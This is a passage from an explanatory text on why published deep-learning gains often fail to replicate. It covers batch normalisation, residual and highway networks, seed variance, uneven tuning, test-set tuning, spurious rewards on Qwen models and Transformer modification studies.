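The paper's abstract reports a 14-fold reduction in training steps, which comes from the third row. Batch normalisation alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The other changes in that row included removing dropout, weakening the penalty on large weights and distorting the training images less.

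Batch normalisation accounts for some of the remaining speed-up, because it made the higher learning rate possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy gave the original Inception a learning rate five times higher, its weights grew until they overflowed. But the baseline could also have used some of the other changes, such as shuffling the training images more thoroughly. Better shuffling raised accuracy by about 1 point, more than the 0.8 points by which the network in the third row beat the baseline. Ioffe and Szegedy thought that shuffling was especially useful with batch normalisation, because each image then appears in a new batch every time. The comparison cannot show whether they were right, because the baseline did not have the better shuffling.

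The step counts also don't separate learning speed from final accuracy. The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.2%, and accuracy usually rises very slowly near the peak. A network that ends up slightly more accurate will pass that level much earlier, even if it learned no faster at the start.

Ioffe and Szegedy reported no repeated runs. Judged against the rough yardstick of 0.14 points, the 0.5-point gain from batch normalisation alone is probably real, although it is no larger than the gap between the best and worst of 50 seeds in the later study. The last network's 2.6-point gain is well beyond chance, but it is the combined effect of batch normalisation and the other changes made with it.

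The paper also reported a record ImageNet result, but the margin was small, so the record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Averaging the predictions of six batch-normalised networks gave a top-5 error of 4.82%, compared with the previous best of 4.94%, a difference of about 120 of the 100,000 test images.

A more convincing result came from a version of Inception with sigmoid units, an older type that is hard to train in deep networks. It never did better than guessing among the 1,000 labels without batch normalisation, but reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalisation and the changed recipe.

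### Residual connections

With batch normalisation and better starting weights, networks with tens of layers could at least begin to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, then ran into what they called the degradation problem, in which adding layers to an ordinary "plain" network eventually makes it worse. These are their error rates on ImageNet:

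| Layers | Plain network | Residual network | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% | 0.06 points |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% | 3.51 points |

The plain network got worse when it went from 18 to 34 layers. The 34-layer network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Training it for three times as long did not fix the problem. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers misclassified more than 60% of the test images.

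This is odd because one could build a 34-layer network exactly as good as the 18-layer one by copying the 18 trained layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent apparently has trouble finding this solution or anything as good. He and colleagues concluded that it is hard for a stack of ordinary layers to learn to pass its input on unchanged.

A residual connection makes that the easy option. It carries the input x around a block of two or three layers and adds it to their output:

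y = x + F(x)

Here F(x) is what the layers in the block compute. If all their weights are zero, F(x) is zero and the block passes x on unchanged. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the ideal output is (3.1, 0.9). The layers in a plain block have to compute the full output, while those in a residual block compute only the correction, (0.1, −0.1). Where the input and output differ in size, the network pads the input with zeros or multiplies it by a learned matrix.

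The addition requires no new weights and almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, number of weights and training recipe. Their comparison isolates the effect of the technique much better than the headline figures for dropout and batch normalisation do.

In a follow-up paper, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the addition does to the gradient. If nothing else happens to the sum between blocks, the input to a late block L is the input to an earlier block l plus everything that the blocks in between have added:

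x_L = x_l + Σ F(xᵢ)

Writing E for the loss, the gradient at the earlier block is then:

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂x_l Σ F(xᵢ))

The 1 represents the direct path, which carries the gradient from the late block to the early one without passing through any weights. The second term adds the gradient that flows through the layers. In a plain network, the gradient is instead a product with one factor per layer.

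In a simplified network with one number per layer, if each layer's output changes by 0.1 when its input changes by 1, ten plain layers multiply the gradient by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. With the same layers, ten residual blocks multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

To test this account, He and colleagues altered the shortcuts of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and took the median of five runs for each version. The unaltered network had an error of 6.61%. When they removed the shortcuts, the error rose above 20%, which they recorded as a failure to train. When they multiplied both the shortcut and the block's output by 0.5, the error was 12.35%. Because the network has 54 blocks, this scaling reduces the gradient carried by the direct path to 0.5⁵⁴ of its original size, which is almost zero.

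They also replaced the shortcuts with small learned layers, which could in principle have learned to pass the input on unchanged. The error was 12.22%, and the error on the training images rose too, so the problem was in training the network rather than in what it could represent.

These results fit the idea of a direct path, but they do not prove that weak gradients caused the original degradation. In 2015, He and colleagues thought that explanation unlikely because their plain networks used batch normalisation and had gradients of a healthy size. They guessed instead that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later study.

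The formula is also only approximate for the original design, which replaces negative values with zero after each addition. The 2016 paper moved that step and the normalisation inside the block, which leaves the sum unchanged. Bouthillier and colleagues later re-tested this design, called PreActResNet. In the 2016 experiments on CIFAR-10, it cut the error from 6.61% to 6.37% with 110 layers, and from 7.61% to 4.92% with 1,001 layers. The benefit at 110 layers was not much larger than the variation between runs, which fits the mixed results of the re-test.

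The gain from residual connections also depends on depth. With 18 layers, the gain of 0.06 points on ImageNet is well within the noise, although the residual network learned faster early on. With 34 layers, the gain of 3.5 points is about 25 times the yardstick of 0.14, so the lack of repeated runs on ImageNet hardly matters. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers had errors of 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%. The improvement from 101 to 152 layers is small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

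On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained residual networks with 20 to 1,202 layers. Test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56. Five runs with 110 layers averaged 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and made almost no mistakes on its training images, but its test error was 7.93%. They attributed this higher error to overfitting and suggested combining such networks with stronger remedies such as dropout.

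"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports results on object detection, where a program has to draw a box around each object and name it. On COCO, a benchmark with 80 kinds of object, replacing the 16-layer VGG network in an existing detection system with a 101-layer residual network raised the standard score from 21.2 to 27.2, a relative gain of 28%. On the smaller PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, the same change raised the score from 73.2 to 76.4.

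These gains come from a whole network that was much deeper than VGG and used batch normalisation, which did not yet exist when VGG appeared in 2014. They show that the new networks were useful for a second task, but not how much the shortcuts contributed. The result that won the 2015 ImageNet competition, a top-5 error of 3.57% from averaging several residual networks, does not isolate the shortcuts' contribution either.

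The 2015 paper covered four benchmarks (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, PASCAL VOC and COCO), two main tasks and a wide range of depths. All the data were photographs, and every network in the controlled comparisons used batch normalisation and no dropout. Kaiming He and colleagues expected the technique to work on other kinds of data but had not tried any.

There was already some independent evidence for the underlying idea. Seven months earlier, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had described the same trouble with deep plain networks and a similar cure. (This is Rupesh Srivastava, and the lead author of the 2014 dropout paper is Nitish Srivastava.) A highway layer computes:

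y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer, and T(x) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the layer passes its input on, and when it is near 1, the layer behaves like an ordinary one. A residual block has no gate and always adds the input and H(x) in full.

In the longer *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the same three researchers compared plain and highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST. To make the comparison fair, they gave both kinds about the same number of weights and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each. Only the plain networks got much worse with depth. At 100 layers, the best highway network's loss was less than a hundredth of the best plain network's. So two groups, using different data and different kinds of layer, had found within a year that a path around the layers makes very deep networks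 trainable.

The gate was unnecessary, at least on CIFAR-10. When He and colleagues put highway-style gates into their 110-layer network in 2016 and tuned the gates' starting value, the error was 8.70%, compared with 6.61% for simple addition. When they gated only the shortcut and started the gate almost fully open, which made the shortcut nearly the same as a residual connection, the error fell to 6.91%.

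## How a gain can depend on a single setup

Honest researchers can report gains that nobody else can reproduce. The photograph classifier's gain of 0.4 points could come from a lucky run, better tuning, another change made at the same time, the choice of test images, or a quirk of the one network the researcher used.

### Picking the best of many noisy runs

Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes to the classifier and none of them has any effect. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 points, the 20 results are 20 draws from the same distribution, and the researcher keeps the highest. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected result is:

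expected best of n runs = average + c(n) × σ

The factor c(n) grows slowly with the number of runs.

| Useless changes tried | c(n) | Expected "gain" of the best one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 points |

The best of 20 useless changes should therefore beat the average by about 0.56 points, more than the classifier's whole gain. Averaging five seeds for each change only reduces this false gain to about 0.25 points, because the researcher still picks the luckiest average. In either case, if the researcher trains the winner again with a new seed, its expected gain is zero.

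David Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* shows how much accuracy can depend on the random seed. Picard trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation was only 0.23 points, but accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Training 500 networks for twice as long raised the average without narrowing the spread much. These networks were about as accurate as networks from 2016, so more accurate ones may vary less.

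Researchers can get a lucky result without searching for a lucky seed. Picard points out that each small adjustment during ordinary trial and error acts like trying a new seed, even if the adjustment doesn't improve the method. Competing teams add more tries, and reviewers tend to favour the highest scores.

The seed is only one source of chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks involving images, text and proteins, with 200 runs for each source. The split of examples into training and test sets caused the most variance, usually more than twice as much as the random starting weights. Automatic hyperparameter tuning, repeated 20 times, caused about as much as the starting weights, because each search settled on somewhat different values. The total variation was about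 as large as the typical published improvement on these tasks.

A measured error rate depends partly on which examples are in the test set. For a classifier with an error rate of 8% on 10,000 photographs, the standard error from this source is about √(0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000), or 0.27 percentage points. Part of this uncertainty cancels when two classifiers are tested on the same photographs, because they make many of the same mistakes. Even so, a noise floor based only on variation between random seeds is too low for judging whether a gain would hold on other photographs.

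### Tuning the new method harder than the old one

If a researcher tries 100 hyperparameter settings for a new method and only one for the baseline, the measured gain includes the benefit of 99 extra attempts. Some of that benefit is luck of the kind just described. The rest comes from better hyperparameters, and tuning would have helped the baseline too.

Uneven tuning happens easily when researchers adjust a new method until it works but copy the baseline's score from an older paper, where the baseline was tuned with less computing power or less effort.

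*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested how much this mattered for networks that predict the next word of a text. The old design was the LSTM, which dates from 1997 and reads a text one word at a time while updating a memory. Papers had reported better results for two newer designs. One was the recurrent highway network, a relative of the highway networks described above, and the other was NAS, which an automatic search had found by trying thousands of candidates.

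Melis and colleagues implemented all three designs in the same code with equal numbers of weights. An automatic tuner then chose the learning rate, the amount of dropout in several places, the penalty on large weights and how to divide the weights between parts of the network. One search took about 1,500 trials. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better.

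| Design | Earlier published result, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Penn Treebank | After equal tuning, Wikitext-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The tuned networks in the table have 24 million weights, and the earlier ones have 24 to 28 million. The LSTM, the old design, went from last place to first on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. The new code and tuning improved it by 10.7 points and the recurrent highway network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

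These differences are larger than chance would produce. Changing the random seed moved perplexity by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and Melis and colleagues treated a difference of 1.0 as reliable. They could not rule out that their own code happened to suit LSTMs. But another team working at the same time got a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank from a carefully tuned LSTM of similar size, so the LSTM's strong result did not depend on one group's software.

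The same experiments show that reusing hyperparameters from another dataset can worsen results. Earlier researchers had often tuned on Penn Treebank and used the same values on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity on Wikitext-2 was 76.3, and retuning lowered it to 65.9. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the tuned designs.

On a third dataset, where the task was to predict single characters, the three designs nearly tied, so the ranking in the table is no more universal than the one it replaced. The results better support the conclusion that the designs differ less than the published scores suggested. Dropout mattered more than the choice of design. Removing its main form raised perplexity on Penn Treebank from 58.3 to 64.5 for the best LSTM and from 62.2 to 71.7 for the highway network.

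Uneven tuning can also work against a new method. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested optimisers designed to work without a hand-picked learning rate. With the default values from their papers, these optimisers did poorly across eight varied tasks compared with a standard optimiser that used one well-chosen set of values for all of them. After a search for better defaults, the best of the new optimisers nearly matched it. Re-tests of optimisers for large language models and of networks that process graphs have also found undertuned baselines.

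### Changing the network and the training recipe together

A new network often comes with a newer training method, so comparing it with an older network makes any gain from the training look like a gain from the design. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several unequal comparisons in metric learning, where a network learns to place similar images close together so that a program can search for them. In one, a widely cited 2017 paper used a 50-layer residual network while its competitors used GoogLeNet, an older design. Before any metric learning, the residual network already found a matching bird photograph 48.7% of the time, against 41.1% for GoogLeNet.

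Another difference was that the code for a 2019 paper froze the batch normalisation parameters during training. Its developers said this added 2 points on the bird photographs, but the paper did not mention it. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method and tuned each method properly, most performed about equally well.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) measured the two contributions separately in *Revisiting ResNets* by adding modern changes, one after another, to a 200-layer residual network of the 2015 type. Each figure is the average ImageNet accuracy of two runs.

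| Change, in the order added | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original design and training | 79.0% |
| Smoother decline of the learning rate | 79.3% |
| 350 passes through the data instead of 90 | 78.8% |
| Averaging the weights over training steps | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random blocks in training) | 80.6% |
| Random distortions of the training images | 81.0% |
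| Dropout near the output | 80.7% |
| Weaker penalty on large weights | 82.2% |
| Two small changes to the network's design | 83.4% |

Training alone accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points. A new network that used this recipe and scored 82.2% would seem to beat the old design by 3.2 points even if its own design were no better. Bello and colleagues had such comparisons in mind, because papers were still measuring new designs against old residual networks trained with dated methods. With the modern recipe and better-chosen sizes, their residual networks matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, a newer family of designs, and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's AI chips.

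The recipe also worked for video classification, where it raised the accuracy of residual networks from 73.4% to 77.4%. Testing a method that combines several changes on a second dataset can therefore confirm that the gain is real without revealing that it has been attributed to the wrong change.

The individual rows are less reliable than the total, because the effect of each change depends on the changes made before it. Longer training at first reduced accuracy through overfitting, and it helped only after the later changes. Dropout also appears to reduce accuracy in the table, which Bello and colleagues traced to the penalty on large weights. In a 50-layer network with the usual penalty, adding dropout lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 82.2%. With a weaker penalty, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 82.7%. The reason may be that dropout acts partly as a penalty on large weights, as it does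 in linear models, so the two together can be too strong. These differences are small for averages of two runs, but they show how a careful ablation could find that dropout helps or hurts depending on a hyperparameter the researcher never varied.

### Tuning on the test set

The textbook rule is not to choose hyperparameters by their test scores, because the setting that scores best does so partly by happening to suit those particular examples. Researchers do it anyway, often because the official test labels are secret and they use the validation set for both tuning and testing. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect.

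The study used five benchmarks, with eight networks on each. It trained every network with 30 random hyperparameter settings, then selected one model by validation score and another by test score. It repeated this 30 times with new divisions of the data. The inflation is the difference between the two selected models' test scores.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, lowest to highest of eight networks | Standard deviation between repeats |
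| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.76–2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26–2.81 points | 1.75–2.73 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.21–1.41 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20–0.85 points | 0.76–0.97 |

The inflation occurred on every benchmark, but in 35 of the 40 cases it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, it would explain less than half of the photograph classifier's 0.4-point gain. Unlike random variation, it is always upward, so averaging more runs does not remove it.

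When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every network on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent networks swapped places, but the difference between them was far smaller than the noise. When only one network was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 networks moved up. Test-set tuning, like uneven tuning in general, is therefore mainly a problem when only one side of a comparison benefits from it.

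We can learn little about rankings from the CIFAR-10 networks, because their scores were too far apart for them to change places easily. The search was also mild, since a person who studies each test score before choosing the next setting could overfit more than 30 random draws do. Within those limits, the results are evidence against test-set reuse as the cause of most vanished gains. They fit the evidence from ImageNet, where models kept their ranking on a rebuilt test set.

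In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues found that most papers used no validation set and reported the best test score seen during training. They considered this a serious flaw, but comparing methods on different networks probably distorted the results more, since the choice of network alone made a difference of 7.6 points on the bird photographs. Nobody has yet repeated the 36,000-model experiment for metric learning.

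### Gains that depend on one family of models

A method can pass every check on one model and fail on the next. A striking case comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of improving language models at tasks such as mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. The training method then computes an advantage for each answer:

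Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

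| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding a Qwen model by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although a coin flip carries no information about mathematics. Under the same training, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse. Qwen models were then the usual choice for this kind of research, so any new reward tested only on Qwen might have looked good. Shao and colleagues re-tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

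The proposed explanation starts with a habit of the Qwen model, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers even though it could not run the code. Those answers were correct more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 95%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training seems to have strengthened a habit that was useful in Qwen and absent or harmful in other models.

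Random rewards should still have no systematic effect, since the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, while rarer words can reach theirs. They argued that clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do.

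Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

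Part of the original gain also came from a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the apparent learning was adaptation to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original team, reported that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

Later experiments complicated both explanations. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the effect of clipping was at most one-seventeenth the size of the main training signal, and found that the Qwen model could improve without clipping. They also got gains from random rewards in a stronger Llama model that had been trained on another model's answers. They proposed that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by accident. Their formula gives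 the expected loss from random rewards as n(G − n)/G when n of G answers are correct. But this equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so the formula explains why strong models have less signal to lose, not why they gain.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed one OLMo model through its training. Random rewards did little for early versions, but some runs improved greatly once the model had begun a late stage of training on selected, task-focused text. Memorised answers cannot fully explain these gains, because the test problems were synthetic. The number of accidentally rewarded mistakes cannot fully explain them either, because a later version gained more on average than an earlier one when both were trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards.

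Luck played a large part too. In one group of 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. A paper that included only that run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points. This spread may also explain why research groups disagreed about which models benefit.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. The practical lesson is less disputed. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect better capabilities, and they recommend testing such methods on several model families.

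### Which repetition exposes which problem

Each of these false or local gains survives some kinds of repetition and fails others.

| Source of the gain | New seed | New dataset | New model | New research team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of many noisy runs | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it by training afresh |
| Uneven tuning | No | Only if someone retunes the baseline | Only if someone retunes the baseline | Only if the team tunes the baseline itself |
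| Better training recipe | No | Often not, since the recipe may help there too | Only if the old and new designs share a recipe | Only if the team separates the two |
| Tuning on the test set | Only the part due to a lucky seed | Exposes it, if nobody tunes on the new test set | No, if the test set stays the same | Only with new test data |
| One model family | No | Sometimes, as with the new arithmetic problems | Exposes it, if the model is from another family | Only if the team uses another family |

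A new team can expose all five problems because it can change everything at once, but teams often copy the baseline's published score, download the same model and keep the original training recipe. Reproducing the gain under those conditions rules out little more than a lucky seed.

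## Whether changes to the Transformer survive re-implementation

Researchers can learn how often published gains hold up by re-implementing many methods in one program and testing them against the same baseline. Two groups have done this for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

A Transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. These numbers pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer lets a token collect information from other tokens, and the feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Both layers have residual connections and, in the usual version, normalise their input first:

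x′ = x + Attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(norm(x′))

The attention layer gives every token it can draw on a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores s into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The weights always add up to 1, and a token whose score is far above the rest gets nearly all the weight.

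### More than 40 changes in one codebase

The Transformer dates from 2017. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to it, but the most widely used models had adopted few. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tried to find out why. They implemented more than 40 changes in one codebase at Google and compared each with a baseline of 223 million weights. With a few exceptions, they kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal. They held the hyperparameters fixed.

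Each network first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. It then trained further on summarising, answering questions and SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A separate experiment trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. To estimate the noise, Narang and colleagues ran the first eighth of the web-text training five times per network.

| Network | Final loss on web text (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | Translation score |
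| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU (multiplies two transformations inside the feed-forward layer) | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMS norm (a simpler normalisation) | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer (five times the weights, but uses only some for each token) | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
| Transparent attention (extra weighted connections between layers) | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 |
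| Universal Transformer (applies one block repeatedly) | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 |

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, but SwiGLU's gain was much larger than the noise. After the first eighth of training, its loss averaged 2.127 (standard deviation 0.003), compared with 2.182 (0.005) for the baseline. The effect of transparent attention depended heavily on the task. Its inventors had proposed it for translation, where it scored slightly above the baseline here too, but it lowered the SuperGLUE score by 17 points.

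The changes that helped were mostly small, like SwiGLU and RMS norm, or else added weights or slowed training. Several others came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used for the tests. These may have helped because their inventors had developed them with similar code and hyperparameters. Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the many failures. The group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

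Narang and colleagues suggested that the changes people adopt tend to be those that reliably help across many tasks. Few of the changes they tested had become popular, which they also took as a sign that most don't transfer easily. This second inference is weaker than the first, because a good method may also be unpopular because people never tried it or because it is awkward to program.

SwiGLU and RMS norm, two of the small changes that did well in the 2021 study, are now standard in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of language models. Their adoption fits the study's results, but it is not fully independent confirmation because Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU, also co-wrote the study.

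### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger networks in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes (their list of 20 methods includes the baseline). Four of the changes involve the same component, QK-Norm, alone or in combination. Every network had about 1.2 billion weights and was trained on 23 billion tokens with the same recipe. They measured success by average accuracy on twelve language tasks.

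Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. Their mean is 48.29% and their standard deviation 0.21 points, which served as the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues then expressed each change's result as a number of standard deviations:

z = (score with the change − 48.29) / 0.21

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline and six scored more than two below it. The other seven were in between. The table lists the top three and the bottom six.

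| Change | What it does | Score | Difference in points | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softpick | gives some tokens an attention weight of exactly zero | 49.22% | +0.93 | 0.00015 |
| HybridNorm | normalises after the addition in the feed-forward half | 48.96% | +0.67 | 0.027 |
| QK-Norm | normalises the numbers behind the attention scores | 48.82% | +0.53 | 0.23 |
| Differential attention | subtracts one set of attention weights from another | 47.79% | −0.50 | 0.27 |
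| LayerScale | starts with each layer's contribution near zero | 47.38% | −0.91 | 0.00018 |
| Hyper-connections | carries several residual streams side by side | 46.26% | −2.03 | below 0.0001 |
| Attention residuals | replaces the sum of earlier layers' outputs with a learned weighted average | 42.18% | −6.11 | below 0.0001 |
| SSMax | multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with text length | 42.08% | −6.21 | below 0.0001 |
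| Sigmoid attention | computes each attention weight separately, without softmax | 32.17% | −16.12 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Researchers often accept a result when p is below 0.05, but if they test 19 useless changes, the probability that at least one falls below that threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. It raises HybridNorm's p-value from 0.0014 to 0.027, which is still below 0.05, and QK-Norm's from 0.012 to 0.23, which is above it.

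By this standard, only Softpick and HybridNorm improved on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues then trained versions of some of the networks with 3 billion weights. At this size, HybridNorm's training failed with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Normalising after the addition is a known cause of instability in deep Transformers, and three failures in the same short window are unlikely to be bad luck. Softpick trained normally and still outperformed the baseline.

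### Small differences in loss, large drops in accuracy

Two of the failures would have looked fairly harmless if judged by loss alone. Sigmoid attention's final loss was only about 2% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax's loss was about 3% above the baseline's, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. Attention residuals were about as accurate as SSMax, even though their loss was 13% above the baseline's.

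The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and a network can predict many of them from grammar and the neighbouring words, but a task may depend on a much rarer skill. In LAMBADA, one of the twelve tasks, the network must predict the last word of a passage, which often requires looking up one particular earlier word. With sigmoid attention, accuracy on this task fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues think the network could no longer concentrate on a single token. This is plausible because their formula divides every weight by the text length, so no token in a text of 1,024 tokens can get a weight above 1/1,024, whereas softmax can give one token nearly all the weight.

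Text length could also have caused the gap between loss and accuracy through the formulas for sigmoid attention and SSMax, which both include it. Training and the loss measurement used texts of 1,024 tokens, but most benchmark questions are much shorter. If the code used the actual length of each question, the attention layers would have behaved differently in the tests than in training. Fixing the length at 1,024 in the formulas would show whether this was the cause.

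The size of sigmoid attention's drop is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report that the eleven tasks other than LAMBADA lost 3 to 8 points each. With LAMBADA included, the average would fall by 6 to 11 points, not 16.

In the 2021 study, loss was a better guide to task performance. Across the networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for SuperGLUE and 0.69 for question answering, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Loss is useful for comparing many variants with little compute, but a network can have a good loss and still have lost one important skill.

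### How strong the statistical evidence is

The corrected p-values in the table are too small, because they are calculated as if the noise floor of 0.21 points were known exactly. That figure comes from three runs, whose scores may have been close together by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.11 to 1.3 points.

The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. With one run of a new method and three of the baseline, it gives a p-value of about 0.06 for Softpick and 0.11 for HybridNorm, even before correction for 19 tests. After correction, only the three largest failures (attention residuals, SSMax and sigmoid attention) remain significant.

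This calculation understates the evidence for Softpick, which Zhao and colleagues also trained with three seeds. Their own test on those runs gives p = 0.0053, or about 0.10 after multiplying by 19, which just misses the usual threshold. They also trained QK-Norm three times, so if the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick all vary equally between seeds, one can estimate the noise from all nine runs. Softpick's corrected p-value then falls to about 0.01. Its second and third runs averaged almost the same as its first, so the first result was not luck. The gain is probably real in this setting, but the evidence is much weaker than 0.00015 implies. The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker still, because it had only one run at this size.

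The noise floor may be too low. Zhao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether each seed also changed the order of the training data. If the order stayed the same, the three runs leave out that source of variation.

A change may still help even if its measured gain was not significant. Even with the original, lenient p-values, a single run had to beat the baseline by about 0.63 points to pass the correction, so the study could easily miss a gain of 0.3 points. Results from larger networks suggest that it did miss some. Zhao and colleagues tested seven promising changes in networks with 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. The biggest gain came from combining QK-Norm with GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, which had gained only 0.34 points in the smaller network. All seven comparisons use the same single baseline run, so if that run scored low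 by chance, every gain would be inflated. But chance is unlikely to account for gains this large, unless scores vary much more between runs of larger networks. "Most changes have no proven gain" is therefore a safer summary than the paper's title.

### Versions that differ from the originals

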